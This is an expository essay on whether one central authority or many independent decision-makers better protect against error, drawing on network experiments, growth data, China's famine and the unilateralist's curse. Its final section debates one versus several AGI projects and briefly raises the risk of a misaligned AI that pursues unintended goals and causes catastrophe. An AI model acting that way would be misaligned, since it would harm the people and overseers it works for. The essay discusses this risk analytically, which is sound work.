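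The researchers ran eight trials, each with one well-connected group and one sparse group working on the same problem from the same starting points. After the first round, the average model in the well-connected groups was 69 percent better than in the sparse groups. By the end, the sparse groups were ahead in all eight trials, both on average and in their best model. The sparse groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the well-connected groups never did. People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those in the sparse groups searched in more varied places.

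Brackbill and Centola designed the task to match the theory they were testing. If a change made someone's model worse, the software restored the old model, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach a better model. Many governments face a similar constraint, since voters may punish a reform that makes things worse for two years even if it would make things better after ten.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reached the opposite conclusion in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. The well-connected groups did better, even though the problem had features that researchers had expected to favour slow communication. Mason and Watts attribute this to how people decided when to explore and when to copy, which depended partly on what they saw their neighbours doing, whereas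 everyone in Lazer and Friedman's model followed a fixed rule.

The kind of problem matters too. In earlier experiments, reported in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Groups divided into local cliques did better on problems that needed a broad search, and groups with more long-distance links did better on the rest. In 2000, the political scientist Ken Kollman, the economist John Miller and Scott Page published a computer model comparing central and decentralised searches for policies. Separate governments searching in parallel did better than a central one on moderately complex problems. On simple problems, a single searcher would find the answer anyway.

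How people decide what to copy from their contacts may matter most. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that sparse networks do better when people copy the most successful person they can see, and well-connected networks do better when people copy the most common solution. When people copy the most common solution, a lucky early result spreads less easily because several people have to adopt it first.

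In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated problem-solvers with different skills, so each could see possible improvements that others missed. They compared copying with collaborating, in which a problem-solver keeps their own solution and asks the others what they would change about it. When 16 problem-solvers only copied, a line in which each had at most two neighbours did better than a fully connected group, but the fully connected group did better when they only collaborated.

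Copying alone raised the average but produced a worse best solution than working in isolation. Collaboration raised the best solution but left some members far behind, because nobody adopted the best answer. Akçakır and colleagues found that well-connected groups could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. For a government, this would mean asking foreign experts how to improve its own tax system before considering whether to replace it with another country's.

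*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports an experiment with networks of 16 people in which tightly clustered groups gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories to explain it. Health ministries in constant contact might therefore track an epidemic very well but all misunderstand it in the same way.

Together, these studies give some support for delaying agreement among governments but little for keeping them ignorant of one another. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, reluctance to change and even garbled communication can all help groups by keeping different solutions in use for longer before the group settles on one.

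### When separate trials pay off

Separate trials can improve policy only if they differ in ways that affect the results. The results of ten versions of one ministry's plan may have a correlation of 0.95, in which case the best version would beat the average by only a third of a standard deviation. A world government could easily run trials that vary more than this, and two hundred states might not if they all hire the same consultants.

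Governments also need results they can compare. The PISA tests, for example, give 15-year-olds in dozens of countries the same questions in reading, mathematics and science. Without such a measure, each education minister can claim success. But a common test encourages every country to neglect whatever the test leaves out, so it can itself become a source of correlated error.

Governments must also be willing to copy each other. Callander and Harstad cite Craig Volden's finding that successful policies in the United States spread mainly between similar states. This caution is reasonable, since a policy that works in Vermont may fail in Texas, but it reduces the number of trials each government learns from. A country that could learn from two hundred independent trials would expect the best to be 2.75 standard deviations above average. If it considers only the ten countries most like itself,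 the expected best falls to 1.54. Pride and rivalry may further reduce the number of countries it is willing to copy.

Finally, the trials must last long enough to show what works before every government adopts the same policy. A reform of early schooling may take twenty years to affect adult earnings, so governments that copy it after two years are mostly relying on its reputation.

Even then, the world can keep an alternative going with little loss. Suppose that nine of the ten regions in the job-training example adopt the best programme and the tenth keeps the second best. The average gain falls only from 1.54 to 1.49 standard deviations, and if the winning programme later turns out to have a hidden flaw, one region is already running something else. But the tenth region bears the whole loss, giving up about half a standard deviation for the benefit of the other nine. A central authority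 could compensate it. Without one, the alternative survives only if some government persists in believing that its own programme is better.

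## What the record of states shows about central and divided authority

Economists have checked Sah's prediction that economies are more volatile in countries where only a few people hold power.

Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates differed more among autocracies than among democracies, and also varied more over time within a single autocracy than within a single democracy. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the variance of growth was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large.

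A democracy would be spreading its risk over four or five independent decision-makers if every dictatorship had only one and rulers' decisions were the only influence on growth. But droughts and commodity prices also affect growth, and they tend to hit harder in poor countries, many of which are dictatorships. The Communist countries' growth figures are also unreliable, though Caplan, who wrote the Econlib post, thinks correcting them would widen the gap.

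Later studies support the finding about volatility. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Electing for stability*, examined each decade from 1960 to 2019 and found that democracies were less volatile. Cuberes and Jerzmanowski (2008), in *Democracy, Diversification, and Growth Reversals*, found that longer-term growth trends also reverse more often and more sharply in non-democracies.

Sah assumed for simplicity that average performance stays the same however few people rule. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) gives reason to doubt this when one person or a small elite holds power. Across 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies and 2.31 percent in autocracies with working institutions, such as Singapore, but only 1.37 percent under personal rule, as in Mobutu's Zaire. Growth was much more variable in both kinds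 of autocracy than in democracies.

An extra percentage point of annual growth, sustained for fifty years, makes a country's income 64 percent higher. Growth was still slower under personal rule after Blattman and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for earlier income trends. They link the slower growth to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. Fear may also lead subordinates to hide bad news from the ruler.

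Economists disagree about why democracies are steadier. Dutt and Mobarak (2016) argue that sharing power among more groups makes policy more stable, and they find that democracies change their budget and trade policies less over time. Quinn and Woolley (2001), in *Democracy and National Economic Performance*, instead credit voters, who dislike risk and punish governments when the economy becomes more volatile. If voters' caution is the main reason, an elected world government could be just as steady. If the main reason is shared power, a world government could still get some of the benefit from its own parliament, courts and provinces. Every democracy in these studies has one national government, so the evidence is about how a government shares power internally.

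### When a leader dies in office

Slumps can bring rulers down, so these comparisons don't prove that rulers cause the booms and slumps. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases in data on 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, and tested whether the change was larger than that country's usual swings.

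Jones and Olken found that changes in economic growth after a leader's death had a variance 31 percent above normal. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, or 2.1 points in an autocracy. They found no detectable effect when democratic leaders died. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the ruler's power. Growth was about as likely to fall as to rise after a death, as one would expect if successors come from the same pool.

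Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death. But in many of the 57 cases growth hardly changed. The poorest countries showed no effect on average, perhaps because their governments were too weak to do much good or harm, a weakness that a singleton by definition would not have.

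Easterly and Pennings (2025), in *Leader value added*, asked which individual leaders made a difference, and found that growth data can identify very few of them. Average growth during a leader's time in office turned out to be almost useless as a guide. A rough calculation with Jones and Olken's figures shows why. Suppose leaders' contributions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while growth varies by 6 points from year to year for other reasons. Over a five-year term, luck still varies by 6/√5, or about 2.7 points. The leader's share of the variance in average growth is then:

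1.5² / (1.5² + 2.7²) ≈ 24 percent

If a country's economy grew 4 points faster than normal under a leader, the best guess is that the leader contributed only about 1 point. This is a reason to distrust arguments based on individual rulers, including Sah's contrast between Lee Kuan Yew and Idi Amin. It also limits what countries can learn from one another, since they can't copy good leadership if they can't tell who provided it.

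Easterly and Pennings also found that autocrats were not much more likely than democratic leaders to stand out as good or bad for growth. This casts some doubt on the contrast Jones and Olken found, since Jones and Olken's sample included only 22 democratic leaders. The evidence that autocracies are more volatile is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual rulers contribute to that volatility.

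### A grain quota that could not change

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959–61, mostly in the countryside. The harvest fell and the government took too much of what remained, but *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that this can't be the whole explanation. After the government had taken its share, rural areas as a whole still had almost three times as much food as they needed to prevent high mortality, but it was in the wrong places.

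The central government aimed to take all the grain each area grew beyond what its people needed for food and seed. It set quotas in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and could not easily change the quotas when a harvest failed. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets its quotas so that each place gets about 134 tons on average.

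| Tons of food (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Taken or delivered every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, every harvest falls by a fifth. Region A still grows the most food but ends up with the least, because a fifth of a large harvest is a bigger loss and its quota stays the same. The total harvest of 336 tons is enough for everyone. If the government had adjusted its quotas to the actual harvest, each place could have had 112 tons.

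If this explanation is right, the famine should have been worst in the most productive regions, and it was. Death rates were higher where grain production per head was higher, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years. Because officials exaggerated harvests at the time, Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, land and population. They also found the pattern in 511 counties by using the 1990 census to count survivors by birth year.

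Officials in the most productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous in carrying out the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, though historians have often blamed local officials' zeal for the famine. Meng and colleagues estimate that the fixed quotas caused 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. They describe this as a rough figure that leaves room for political causes.

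Better information might have saved many lives. About seven men made nearly all the decisions on quotas, and a purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who could have projected the harvest. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, but the other leaders did not act. They also had a reason to keep quotas fixed, because local officials had less to gain from lying about a harvest if their reports didn't change the quota. But keeping quotas fixed also meant ignoring true reports.

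Central coordination can be fragile even when everyone is honest. In *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, Veetil (2017) simulated agents trying to line up in numerical order. A central coordinator arranged them in one step, but an agent who reported the wrong number could take someone else's place. When neighbours sorted themselves by swapping places, the process took much longer, but mistakes disrupted it less.

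Dividing China into independent provinces would not have been enough to prevent the famine. In the example, the city grows nothing and would starve unless the farming regions sold it grain. A flexible central quota would have fed all three places. But the government had also banned private grain stores and markets and prevented peasants from moving elsewhere, which removed the ways local people might have made up for its error.

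China's famine is only one case, and it is famous because it went so badly, but the problem was not unique to China. More than 60 percent of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in centrally planned economies, and the Soviet famine of 1932–33 also seems to have been worst in productive regions. China's government later lowered its quotas permanently, so even a highly centralised state could learn from its mistake. It also began buying grain from Canada and Australia in 1961, whereas a world government that made the same mistake everywhere would have had only its own reserves.

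### One emperor or many kings

Some historians go much further and argue that Europe industrialised first because nobody ruled all of it. The geographer Jared Diamond argues that one ruler's decision could halt innovation throughout China, while an inventor or explorer in Europe could look for another patron. China's court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese state existed to continue them. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal but eventually got ships from Spain.

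If five patrons each have an independent 20 percent chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one will is 67 percent. Having several patrons helps bad projects as well as good ones. The experts who advised against Columbus's plan were right that Asia was too far away to reach by sailing west, and his voyage began a catastrophe for the people of the Americas.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that European thinkers could escape a hostile ruler by moving to another state. He also stresses that they shared Latin and wrote to one another across borders, so Europe had a single market for ideas despite its many governments. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that modern growth became possible because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire.

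Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, suggest why China kept reuniting and what disadvantages this had. In their model, a state's army weakens with distance from its capital. China faced one severe threat, from nomads on its northern frontier. Small states could not afford enough defence against it, but an empire could, particularly with a capital near the frontier. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, which an empire with one capital would have struggled to meet.

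The historical evidence broadly fits the idea that nomadic threats from the north favored unification in China. One additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance that China would be unified in the long run. When China was unified, its capital was at Chang'an or Beijing, both in the north, more than 80% of the time.

A unified China didn't have to pay to arm against rival states, and its taxes were lower. In 1750, the average European paid taxes worth 58 grams of silver a year, compared with about 12 grams in China. But China lost much of its population when the empire collapsed. The population fell by about a third between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest, and by up to a quarter when the Mongol dynasty fell. Europe had more wars, but only two before 1750 killed more than five million people, compared with five in China. Europe's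 only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome was the Black Death, which crossed borders easily.

Ko and colleagues suggest that these collapses destroyed knowledge and repeatedly interrupted China's growth. Their figures warrant caution because collapsing states lose count of their people. Official records show the population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century, while a modern estimate puts the later population at 23 million.

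Their argument also differs from Diamond's in that he worries about an emperor's bad decisions, while they are mainly concerned with invaders who could bring down a whole empire. A world government would have no foreign invaders to fear, though it could still collapse through civil war. It would also keep China's advantage of not having to arm against rivals.

The larger claim about Europe is hard to test because it rests on so few cases. Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before it pulled ahead, and for much of that time China had the more advanced economy. India was also divided for long periods without industrialising first. Scholars have proposed many other causes for Europe's success, including late marriage, better-educated workers and greater respect for inventors. Rivalry also brought Europeans high taxes and frequent wars. Competition between states may have helped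 Europe, but nobody can say how much of its success was due to division.

### Governments that copy their neighbours

Separate states protect against shared error only if they decide independently. The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusually good test of this independence, because most governments faced the same threat within a few months of one another. A team led by Abiel Sebhatu studied the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The countries acted at strikingly similar times, even though they differed in hospital capacity, the age of their populations and how far the virus had spread. *Follow my leader*, the researchers' summary from the Stockholm School of Economics, attributes this to the way policies "rub off" from one country to another.

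Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, followed OECD countries daily from January 2020 to March 2022. After taking each country's own epidemic into account, they found that governments tended to tighten restrictions when their neighbours had just done so, but showed no sign of following when neighbours relaxed them. Curini and colleagues suggest that some restrictions therefore lasted longer than they should have. Copying was stronger in countries with weaker institutions.

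Fear of blame may explain part of this. ECAEF's *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an essay by one of the researchers, says that journalists constantly compared countries' responses, so a government that did the same as its neighbours had a defence if the policy failed. Hanson had made a similar argument about regulators early in the pandemic.

It could still have been sensible for governments to copy restrictions from abroad, since infections cross borders and a neighbour's outbreak is a warning. These studies show that governments' decisions were linked, not that they were wrong. But the one-way copying weakens the idea that countries correct each other's mistakes. If the errors of any two of 38 governments had a correlation of 0.5, the 38 would spread risk only about as well as two governments whose errors were independent.

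Hanson has more recently argued that the problem extends beyond policy to cultural norms. In his view, cultures improve much as species do: many small societies try different norms, and those with harmful norms shrink or copy their more successful neighbours. Trade, schooling and mass media have merged most of these societies into a few large cultures with a common elite, while peace and wealth have made it easier for a society with bad norms to survive. Norms still change, but they can drift in a bad direction for a long time because there is less variety to choose from and less pressure to abandon harmful ones.

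His main example is falling birth rates. More than half of all countries, including ones as different as Iran, Brazil and South Korea, now have so few births that their populations will eventually shrink without immigration. But longer schooling and better contraception could produce the same pattern without a shared elite culture, and many people don't consider smaller families a mistake. The survey evidence that countries' values have grown further apart also counts against his argument.

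If Hanson is right, the world has already lost much of the variety that a singleton might destroy, so creating one would do less harm. It would still do some, because a government that doubts the consensus can act on its doubts today, as Sweden did in the spring of 2020, and a singleton could forbid that.

### From countries to the world

No government has ever ruled the whole world, but Jones and Olken's estimate gives a rough idea of how much a world dictator could affect growth. If world dictators varied as much as national autocrats do, the world's growth rate would vary between them with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. After twenty years under a dictator one standard deviation below average, the world would be about a third poorer than under an average one.

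If two hundred countries of equal size each had an independent autocrat instead, their rulers would make average growth vary by only 0.15 points. If the rulers' effects had a correlation of 0.2, it would vary by about 0.95 points. Real countries are very unequal in size, so the rulers of the largest economies would matter more than this calculation assumes.

The estimate could be too low for a world dictator, because the countries in the data had outsiders to trade with, borrow from and learn from. It could also be too high, because rivalry between states encouraged some of the worst policies. For example, China exported grain to pay for industrial equipment while it was trying to catch up with richer countries, and a world government would have no other countries to catch up with.

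Size alone doesn't make a government unworkable. India's government rules more people than lived on Earth in 1800, through elections and a federal system. The studies of growth suggest that such limits on power matter a great deal, so those studies are better evidence against a world dictator than against an elected world government. They offer little evidence on whether two hundred elected governments would be safer than one.

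The growth data also cover mainly failures whose damage stayed within one country. Machel's policies, for example, ruined Mozambique's economy but not France's. Almost all the data come from after 1945, so they leave out both world wars, in which decisions by a few governments devastated many other countries.

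## When many independent decision-makers are the greater danger

Separate decision-makers protect one another only when one's failure doesn't spread to the rest. In 1914, a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew five great powers into war within about a week. If any one decision-maker can ruin everyone, each additional one adds to the danger.

Suppose that each of n actors independently has a chance p of making a mistake that ruins everyone. The world escapes only if none of them makes it, so:

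chance of global ruin = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the risk that at least one does is 1 percent with one actor, about 10 percent with ten and 87 percent with two hundred. To bring the risk from two hundred actors down to 1 percent, each would have to cut its chance to about 1 in 20,000.

### How much spreading it takes

The ten regions that each faced a 10 percent chance of ruin were safer deciding separately because every failure was contained. Now suppose a share s of local disasters spreads worldwide. Each region then has a 0.1s chance of ruining everyone, and the chance of global ruin is 1 − (1 − 0.1s)¹⁰. A single body deciding for all ten has a 10 percent chance of ruining everyone, whatever s is. Separate decisions are therefore riskier once s exceeds about 10.5 percent.

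| Share of local disasters that spread | One body decides | Ten decide independently | Ten decide, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 3% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| 25% | 10% | 22% | 19% |
| 100% | 10% | 65% | 54% |

*Chance of losing all ten regions*

Independent decisions raise the average damage if any disasters spread between regions. When 5 percent of disasters spread, ten independent regions are half as likely as a single body to lose everything, but each region's chance of ruin rises from 10 percent to 14 percent. Separate decisions are then worth having only if losing every region at once is much worse than losing the same number separately.

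This break-even point holds only if all the decision-makers are equally competent. If the single body had only a 5 percent chance of a ruinous policy, separate decisions would become riskier once 5 percent of local disasters spread. If its chance were 20 percent, the break-even point would be 22 percent. The number of actors matters even more. With two hundred states instead of ten regions, the break-even point falls to about half of one percent.

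Correlation hardly changes the break-even point. With the same common cause as in the earlier example (last column), it is still about 10.3 percent, because a shared cause also leaves fewer separate failures that could spread.

The calculation also assumes that one body takes one chance where ten bodies take ten. That is true of a policy the body adopts either everywhere or nowhere. But a world government that ran ten laboratories working on dangerous pathogens would take ten chances of a leak, just as ten states with one laboratory each would. Merging the governments reduces that danger only if the new government closes some laboratories or makes them safer.

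Nobody knows the value of s for most policies, and it must vary widely. It is close to zero for a bad pension law and could be close to one for the release of a highly contagious virus. The same calculation can therefore favour separate states for pensions and a common authority for pathogens.

### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a distinction that helps to sort these cases. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, meaning something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other possibilities:

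- under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when each household maintains one stretch of a flood wall;
- under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

Cutting carbon emissions is close to the ordinary case of a sum, since a tonne saved has the same effect wherever someone saves it.

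Variety among independent actors has opposite effects under the two rules. When more countries try, the best effort tends to be further above the average, as with policy trials, but the worst tends to be further below it. Having more countries therefore tends to improve the best vaccine but lower the worst standard of laboratory safety.

The rules also change people's incentives. Everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to act when only the best effort counts, but when the smallest effort counts, anyone who slacks immediately harms everyone, including themselves. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions therefore fall short of the efficient level by less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and by more under the best-shot rule. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An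 Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed these predictions.

That is some comfort for a world of separate states, but the least willing state still determines how much the others contribute. Hirshleifer showed in a 1985 correction that each party has a maximum it would contribute, however much the other gives. If one country would spend at most $3 billion on laboratory safety and its neighbour would spend $8 billion, both end up spending $3 billion, because the neighbour gains nothing by spending more alone. The neighbour would do better to pay for improvements in the first country's laboratories. States can make that kind of bargain without a world government, though it gets harder when there are two hundred of them and some refuse to let inspectors in.

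### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning actors can endanger everyone too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and temperatures fall worldwide.

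In their model, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. If V is −1, so that the initiative is harmful, any one agent mistakes it for a good idea about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is then:

1 − 0.84ᴺ

The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty, even though none of them is selfish or rash. Condorcet's theorem concerns a group's typical judgment, but here the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgment, which tends to overshoot by more as the group grows.

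Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to do it for rabbits to become the country's most reviled pest.

A majority vote works well against the curse. With five agents and a value of −1, it reduces the chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead from 58 percent to 3 percent. If one agent decided for the whole group, the chance would be 16 percent. This counts against both unilateral action and giving the decision to one person.

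Agents who can't communicate can still protect the group by being more cautious. On the paper's assumptions, four agents do best if each acts only when it estimates an initiative's value to be above 1 instead of above zero. The chance of a harmful initiative worth −1 going ahead then falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, while one worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time. To set the right threshold, the agents need to know roughly how many others could act.

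Scientists have managed such restraint without a world authority. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. These scientists knew one another and had similar aims, which made agreement easier than it would be among rival states. National laws don't ensure such restraint, because researchers can work in whichever country has the most permissive rules.

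The curse works in reverse when any one state can block a project. If five states must all approve an initiative worth +1, and their estimates vary as before, at least one will reject it 58 percent of the time. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, for example. Independent states may therefore carry out too many dangerous projects that one state can start alone, and too few useful ones that need everyone's consent.

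One objection is that many advances in history came from people who defied nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that it isn't clear whether more conformity would have made history go better. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that past societies were so deferential that a push towards independent action did them good. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case on their concession.

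Both replies are plausible, but the historical record is a poor guide to the worst cases. Ellsberg's leak could not have killed a billion people. If unilateral actions bring many moderate benefits and very rarely cause a catastrophe, a record without a catastrophe will make them look better than they are.

### A world that technology makes fragile

New technology could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

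Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop every small group within their borders from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

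He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and a world government would not help equally with all of them.

**Easy mass destruction.** Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about eight thousand such people. This is a weakest-link problem because policing would have to be very effective everywhere. If two hundred states each had a 99.9 percent chance of preventing an attack that could devastate the world, there would still be an 18 percent chance that at least one would fail.

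During the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles were so hard to find that neither side could expect to destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, striking first would have been an advantage, and each side might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. A global authority could order both sides to disarm.

Independent decision-makers can cause a catastrophe through many small harms. Climate change, for example, would threaten civilisation if the planet warmed by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Each country would still gain by leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others, but a global authority could make them all pay.

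In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. If a similar mistake had concealed a danger to the whole planet, perfect coordination would not have helped, since everyone would have agreed to go ahead. A single global decision-maker would protect against such a mistake only if it checked more carefully or ran fewer tests, and it might have fewer outsiders to question its calculations.

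Bostrom argues that civilisation could be protected against most of these vulnerabilities only with both near-perfect policing and strong global governance. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and computers scan the recordings for signs of danger. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He counts the vulnerabilities as a reason to build such a system, to be weighed against the obvious reasons not to, but doesn't conclude that anyone should build it.

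His argument supports a narrower authority than a full world government. It would need to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave most other policies, such as schools and taxes, to separate states and keep the benefits of their variety. But an authority strong enough to stop any state from building a weapon might also be strong enough to take over everything else.

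### Competition that nobody controls

Separate societies may also fail to stay different. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future," in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win conflicts over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but groups that kept hunting and gathering had to move, change or die out.

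Competition can therefore act as a common cause. A thousand tribes made their own decisions, yet nearly all their descendants became farmers. If a harmful practice gives a military or economic advantage, states that refuse it may lose out to states that adopt it, however many states there are at the start.

Assadi's more speculative examples, drawing on Bostrom and Hanson, concern the far future. Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might evolve to work harder and harder, and might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Among settlers spreading through space, those who cared only about claiming more resources and reproducing might displace the rest.

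Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements among many states, or a lasting advantage for defence that lets societies ignore their rivals. Assadi assumes that such a future would be unavoidable without any of them. On that assumption, someone who thinks each has a 50 percent chance of appearing when the others are absent must put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 percent or more.

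Competition may not be so powerful. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser restrictions might help their economies. Assadi replies that rapid growth and technological change may have weakened competitive pressure only temporarily. A future shaped by evolution also need not be bad, since competition produced much that people now value. Hanson's worry about drifting cultural norms is roughly the opposite, that there is too little competition. Both dangers could be real, in which case the best arrangement would have enough rivalry to expose mistakes but not so much that everyone has to adopt harmful practices to keep up.

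### When the remedy is the danger

A global authority strong enough to prevent catastrophes could also cause one. Bostrom grants that it would create a "single point of failure." A harmful ideology or interest group might capture it, along with its surveillance system and the nuclear weapons he suggests it might keep to deter anyone from breaking away.

Suppose separate states have a 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe in the next century, and a world authority would cut this to 5 percent. If a permanent tyranny would be equally bad, the authority makes the world safer only if its chance of becoming one is below about 16 percent. Nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe or of tyranny with much confidence, so this calculation shows what people disagree about but doesn't settle it.

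Governments can also contain particular dangers without creating a singleton. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Bostrom suggests partial measures for biology, such as background checks on laboratory staff and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers and may work only for a time. Agreement can also be slow when states see their security at stake, and decades of work on nuclear disarmament produced only limited cuts.

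Some critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis are more optimistic about invention. Independent researchers may find defences, such as vaccines against a new pathogen, as well as dangers, and one success can protect everyone. Suppose that six inventions remain, including one dangerous technology and its only antidote, and that they arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. The chance that it comes first or at the same moment rises to 60 percent if they arrive two at a time, and to 70 percent if they arrive three at a time. In this example, more inventors working at once would make the world safer.

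But that result assumes that every danger has an antidote and that people can use it immediately. A vaccine takes months to manufacture and distribute, while a virus can spread in weeks, and there may never be a complete defence against nuclear weapons. A singleton could also fund many competing research teams, so the argument supports having many inventors more than having many governments.

### One advanced AI project or several

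These arguments all apply to the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build it. Its best guess is that merging them would probably do more harm than good, but it describes this conclusion as very uncertain.

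A single project would remove the race between Western companies, which gives each a reason to neglect safety. But Forethought thinks regulation could reduce much of that pressure anyway, and competition can also encourage companies to publish safety research and expose faults in each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computers might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to be careful, or it might prompt China to speed up. A single project might guard its secrets better, but it would also be a more attractive target for theft.

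Forethought's deciding objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival able to detect wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Checks and balances could help, but the project might ignore them once it became powerful enough.

One objection is that this analysis ignores how many projects are taking the risk. Each project might build a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a single such system might be able to cause a catastrophe that well-behaved systems could not prevent. If each of five projects had an independent 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 percent. People who make this objection want very few projects, each under close control.

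Those who favor having several projects reply that one success might be enough. A responsible company could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce evidence of danger that persuades the others to be more careful. If each of five projects has an independent 40 percent chance of solving the problem, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one solves it and a 99 percent chance that at least one does not. Five projects are therefore much better than one if AI safety is a best-shot problem, where one success is enough, but much worse if it is a weakest-link problem, where every project must succeed.

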